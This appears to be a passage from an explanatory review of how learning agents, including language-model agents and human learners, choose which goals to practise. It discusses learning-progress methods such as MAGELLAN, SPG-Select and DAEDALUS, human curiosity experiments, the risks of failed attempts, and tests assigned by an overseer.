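Even with perfect measurements, practising whatever is improving fastest isn't always the best choice. Pappalardo and colleagues give three conditions under which this rule is optimal: all tasks matter equally, practising a task has no immediate effect on the others, and practising it doesn't change how well the agent learns later. These conditions rarely hold. On the island, for instance, learning to throw the rock was useful mainly because it produced more cubes for building.

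### Predicting progress on goals never tried

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses the blind spot by having an agent predict its progress on goals it hasn't tried from its results on similar ones. The agent was a small language model (248 million parameters) trained by reinforcement learning in Little-Zoo, a text world where its goals were to pick up objects and to grow plants, herbivores and carnivores. Most goals (80%) were impossible because the scene lacked something necessary, such as the water needed to grow a plant. Only 0.1% of goals involved growing a carnivore.

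MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the language model to estimate the agent's chance of success on any goal from its description. It trains this estimator on the agent's recent results. The model represents similar goals in similar ways, so a success with one plant also raises the estimate for other plants. MAGELLAN keeps earlier versions of the estimator and measures progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current version's estimate and an earlier version's. A goal can therefore show progress before the agent has attempted it. The agent chooses goals with probability proportional to this progress, except for a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20% over training.

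Gaven and colleagues compared this with four other ways of measuring progress:

- regularly testing the agent on every goal
- regularly testing it on a sample from each group of goals, using groups defined by experts
- recording results separately for each goal the agent practises
- recording practice results by expert-defined group

The main comparison left out regular testing because it required too many extra attempts. Even the version that sampled from groups used 2,048 test attempts per group for every 1,000 training attempts. The comparison covered MAGELLAN, the two methods that rely on practice results, and purely random choice. Each method trained an agent for 500,000 attempts on 25,000 goals, in eight separate runs.

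MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups that reached a success rate of at least 90% on every kind of possible goal. The method with these groups learned faster, but the researchers had helped it a great deal by putting all the impossible goals in a separate group. When it chose at random, it chose between groups, so it rarely picked an impossible goal. MAGELLAN chose randomly among individual goals, four fifths of which were impossible. Even at the end of training, when 20% of its choices were random, it wasted about 16% of its attempts on impossible goals.

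The researchers also compared each method's estimates with the agent's actual success rate on goals it had never practised. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Separate record for each goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Grow a plant | 5 | 78 | 3 |
| Grow a herbivore | 8 | 34 | 6 |
| Grow a carnivore | 30 | 0 | 28 |

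The method that keeps a separate record for each goal started every new goal with an estimated success rate of zero. That estimate was far too low for picking up objects, which the agent could nearly always do. It was exactly right for growing carnivores, but only because agents trained with this method never learned to do so. An agent can therefore estimate its competence in a domain perfectly and still have no skill there.

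Similarity between goals can also make MAGELLAN's predictions wrong. After training, it had grouped a few carnivore goals with the impossible ones, probably because the agent hadn't fully mastered that category. Its predictions also depend on the agent already making progress on a related goal. When the researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was learning to grow carnivores, the agent using MAGELLAN continued with similar new goals and did better than agents using the other methods that lack expert-defined groups. MAGELLAN had no advantage when the goals were replaced while the agent was making no progress on any of them.

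A language model's general knowledge can sometimes fill this gap. Before training began, Pappalardo and colleagues asked a language model which tasks would help a learner with others, and what the learner should be able to do before practising a task directly would be useful. They combined the answers with measured progress on 256 goals in the game Craftax. This method made substantial progress on some individual target tasks where choosing goals by learning progress alone achieved little or nothing. When the aim was to improve on all the tasks, the gains were modest for one type of learner and larger for another that could reuse behaviours it had already learned.

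### Evidence that people follow progress

In the monster experiment, Ten and colleagues tested whether people's choices depended on learning progress. They measured each person's success rate over the last 15 guesses in a monster family, and compared the earlier and later parts to see whether the person was improving. A model with both the success rate and its change fitted 71% of the people expecting a test, and 74% of the rest, better than a model with only one of them.

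Of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out families where they did badly. The second group also spent more and more of their time on the family with random answers.

However, the average weight people gave to progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06, with a standard deviation of about 0.64). With a spread this wide, many people must have moved away from families where they were improving. So the experiment shows that progress affects people's choices, but not that most people seek it.

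*Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer, 2021) compared 16 models of the choices of 159 people who weren't expecting a test. The model that most often performed best combined success rates with changes in both success and uncertainty. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it, and that novelty also influenced where they went next.

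People can also make progress while failing every time. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone trying combinations on a lock. Every attempt fails until the last, but each one rules out a combination. They call this latent learning progress, and tested for it with the original potion game, played by people. Before a player has solved a potion, their measure is

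1 − recipes tried / possible recipes

and it drops to zero once the player has found the recipe. A player who has tried three of a potion's 12 recipes therefore has a value of 0.75, and ordinary learning progress would still be zero.

In a comparison of five models of how 175 people chose potions, the model that combined success rates with latent progress accounted for 63% of players, and the model with ordinary learning progress accounted for 12%. On average, people preferred potions they hadn't yet mastered but were close to solving, which is nearly the opposite of what a greedy rule would choose.

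Eight players behaved much more like an agent that retreats into domains where it already looks competent. They kept choosing a few potions they could already make and succeeded 67% of the time, but scored only 46% on the final test, where the potions were assigned. Eight players are too few to show much about how common this is, but their results show that some people build good records by picking goals they can already meet.

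Latent progress would help the builder if each failed climb ruled out one of a known number of routes. In the potion game, the right recipe always works, so one failure is enough to rule out a recipe. But when success depends partly on luck, a good route can fail on the first try, and an agent that then rules it out will repeat the hot stove effect.

### Extra practice for weak skills

In *What to Practice Next?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in a method called SPG-Select. It chooses practice tasks for a language-model agent that learns by storing lessons from its attempts, while its weights stay fixed.

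1. **Warm-up.** The agent practises randomly chosen tasks, which make up 40% of its total practice.
2. **Skill profile.** From the successes and failures, SPG-Select estimates four skills, each between 0 and 1. It also estimates how difficult each task is and how much it depends on each skill, so that failing a hard task counts less against the agent than failing an easy one.
3. **Extra weight on weak skills.** Every 0.1 by which one skill is below another multiplies its weight by about 2.7. With skills of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the weakest gets about three quarters of the total weight.
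4. **Choice.** For every available task, SPG-Select predicts how much an attempt would raise each estimated skill. It multiplies these predictions by the weights, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the task with the highest total.
5. **Update.** The agent attempts the task, SPG-Select revises the profile, and the agent stores what it learned.
6. **Restart.** After every 50 choices, SPG-Select discards its data on which tasks raise the profile, since these go out of date as the agent changes. It keeps the profile, and the agent keeps its lessons.

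A task can be chosen even if its predicted success rate is low, so a poor record no longer rules it out. The four skills are unnamed patterns that SPG-Select infers from which tasks the agent tends to pass or fail together.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with an agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, using simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and three ways of storing lessons. After practice, the agent attempted new tasks without further learning. The table compares SPG-Select with uniform sampling, which works through the practice tasks in random order.

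| Lessons stored as | ALFWorld, uniform | ALFWorld, SPG-Select | WebShop, uniform | WebShop, SPG-Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills (SkillRL) | 57.7% | 59.2% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Insights (ExpeL) | 26.1% | 39.3% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Reflections (Shared Reflexion) | 30.1% | 36.3% | 18.3% | 21.4% |

The gains range from 1.49 to 13.18 percentage points on ALFWorld and from 0.93 to 3.13 on WebShop. Each figure averages only three runs, and results with uniform sampling on ALFWorld had a standard deviation of four to five points between runs. The smallest gains could therefore easily be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the largest. With ExpeL on WebShop, the agent completed slightly more purchases correctly, but its average score with partial credit fell from 56% to 47%.

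Both the uncertainty bonus and the extra weight on weak skills seem to help. In single runs on ALFWorld, removing the bonus lowered success by 4.5 to 6.7 points, and with SkillRL it eliminated the advantage over uniform sampling. Removing the extra weight lowered success by about two points with SkillRL and ExpeL but by 18.7 with Shared Reflexion.

The main limitation is that SPG-Select measures changes in its estimate of the agent's skills, not in the skills themselves. It calculates the change from each attempt before the agent has stored the lesson from that attempt. According to Denrell's theorem about Bayesian learners, a sound estimate shouldn't rise on average. If attempts at some task predictably raise the estimate, SPG-Select can't distinguish real improvement from an initial estimate that was too low or an overestimate of the task's difficulty.

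Zhang and colleagues checked the measure by testing an agent on the same tasks before and after it stored new lessons. Across 50 experiments, its success rate rose in 36 and stayed the same in 14. This is encouraging, but estimated progress was positive in all 50, so the experiments can't show whether real progress would have been smaller if the estimate had been low or negative.

### Failures the agent can learn to overcome

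SPG-Select needs a ready-made collection of tasks. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, describe a system that invents its own tasks and looks for ones the agent will fail at first. An "explorer" agent proposes a task and completes it to make sure it is possible. A "solver" agent then tries it. After each failure, another model writes or revises advice, and the solver starts the task again with access to the advice.

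DAEDALUS keeps the advice only if the solver fails at least once and then succeeds three times in a row. A task is too easy if the solver never fails and too hard if it fails eight times. In either case, the explorer adjusts the difficulty, up to five times, so the system tries easier versions of a hard task before dropping it. It also surveys the environment in advance and spreads the tasks across its areas, so the solver can't work in only one.

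The advice raised success rates from 44.3% to 60.2% on AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps), from 57.5% to 67.5% on a customer-service benchmark, and from 31.7% to 36.0% on business tasks. Edy and colleagues also built the system in stages to find out which parts mattered. The AppWorld results are below.

| Source of the advice | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No advice | 44.3% |
| One long exploration, without set tasks | 35.7% |
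| 90 explorations, without set tasks | 38.7% |
| Attempts at set tasks, advice not tested | 54.5% |
| Attempts at set tasks, advice tested by retrying | 59.0% |
| Full system | 60.2% |

Exploration alone made the agent worse. The largest improvement came from using the solver's own attempts, and testing the advice added several more points. The test also guards against notes like the one that misled the island agent about stacking blocks, because a note that a task is impossible can't lead to three successes in a row unless the solver ignores it.

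However, the test can let useless advice through. If the solver has a 50% chance of success at a task whatever advice it gets, then about 53% of the time it will fail at least once and then succeed three times in a row before reaching eight failures. DAEDALUS would then store advice that made no difference. This may not matter much while the collection is small, but more practice eventually did harm. The success rate on AppWorld peaked after 90 sessions and fell to about 54% when the researchers continued to 140. They found that when a larger collection of advice was merged, the result misstated when some of the advice applied.

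Generating the advice for AppWorld cost about $110, compared with about $3 for each run of the test. Five sessions produced more than half of the improvement. The full system gained 15.9 points, but it used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to help the solver, GPT-5.4-mini. When GPT-5.4-mini did everything, the gain was 6.9 points.

### When failures do harm

MAGELLAN, SPG-Select and DAEDALUS all practised in simulated environments, where a failed attempt uses only time and computing, but elsewhere exploration can be dangerous. Even if the builder could never succeed at climbing, it would try and fail about 18 times in its first 1,000 attempts under UCB1 and about 50 times under random choice. That might be acceptable if it only fell onto sand, but not if each fall broke something. None of these rules accounts for that difference unless the designer subtracts the expected harm from a domain's value.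 An agent can also practise dangerous tasks in a simulator first, though it will then learn only what the simulator reproduces.

Remembering failures can also hurt an agent's performance. In the experiment by Wang, An and colleagues, a few failed actions in an agent's history slightly lowered its chance of completing the task. DAEDALUS reduces this risk by passing on the tested advice without the record of failed attempts. An agent that tried more hard tasks and kept every failure in its history might get worse at them.

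### Tests the agent does not choose

An overseer can also choose the agent's tasks, at least temporarily. The agent in the earlier example had a recorded success rate of 88% overall and 40% in its weak domain, but its true rates were 70% on an even mix of tasks from both domains and 50% in the weak domain. If an overseer assigns it 50 random tasks from each domain, it should succeed at about 70 of the 100. The resulting estimates will usually be within about eight percentage points of its true overall rate and about 14 points of its true rate in the weak domain.

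The test corrects both errors because the agent's earlier results don't affect what it attempts. This holds only if the overseer fixes the number of tasks in advance and keeps the results separate from the agent's own record. With its usual choice of tasks, the agent would have succeeded about 88 times in 100 attempts, so the test leads to about 18 fewer successes.

An agent could try to write its own test. Edy and colleagues gave nine models the tasks that DAEDALUS had created, and compared the results with those from the official AppWorld test. The two tests put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. But the success rates differed, because DAEDALUS had adjusted its tasks to the abilities of GPT-5.4-mini. Tasks made this way can show which of two agents is better, but not how often either would succeed at ordinary work.

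Expecting a test can also change what people practise. In the monster experiment, 88 of the 196 people who expected a test mastered all three learnable families, a larger share than among people who did not expect one. But those who expected a test and did not master all three had typically chosen families that were too hard for them, including the random one.

A test doesn't close a skill gap by itself. The final test in the potion game gave players no feedback, so it could reveal which recipes they didn't know but couldn't teach them any. Even with feedback, a short test provides little practice. In the earlier example, where 50 climbs raise the builder's success rate from 10% to 90%, a test of ten climbs would raise it only to 26%. If the builder still succeeds at building 75% of the time and follows a greedy rule, it will return to building after the test.

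Suppose the overseer assigns all 50 climbs instead. By the end, the builder can climb successfully 90% of the time, but it succeeded in only about half of the 50 climbs because it was still learning. If it judges itself by its average over all attempts, it will rate climbing below building and stop climbing again, despite having improved. Another 20 climbs would show its new ability, but adding them to the old record would raise its average only to about 59%. The builder would have to replace the old record with the new results, or at least give recent attempts much more weight.
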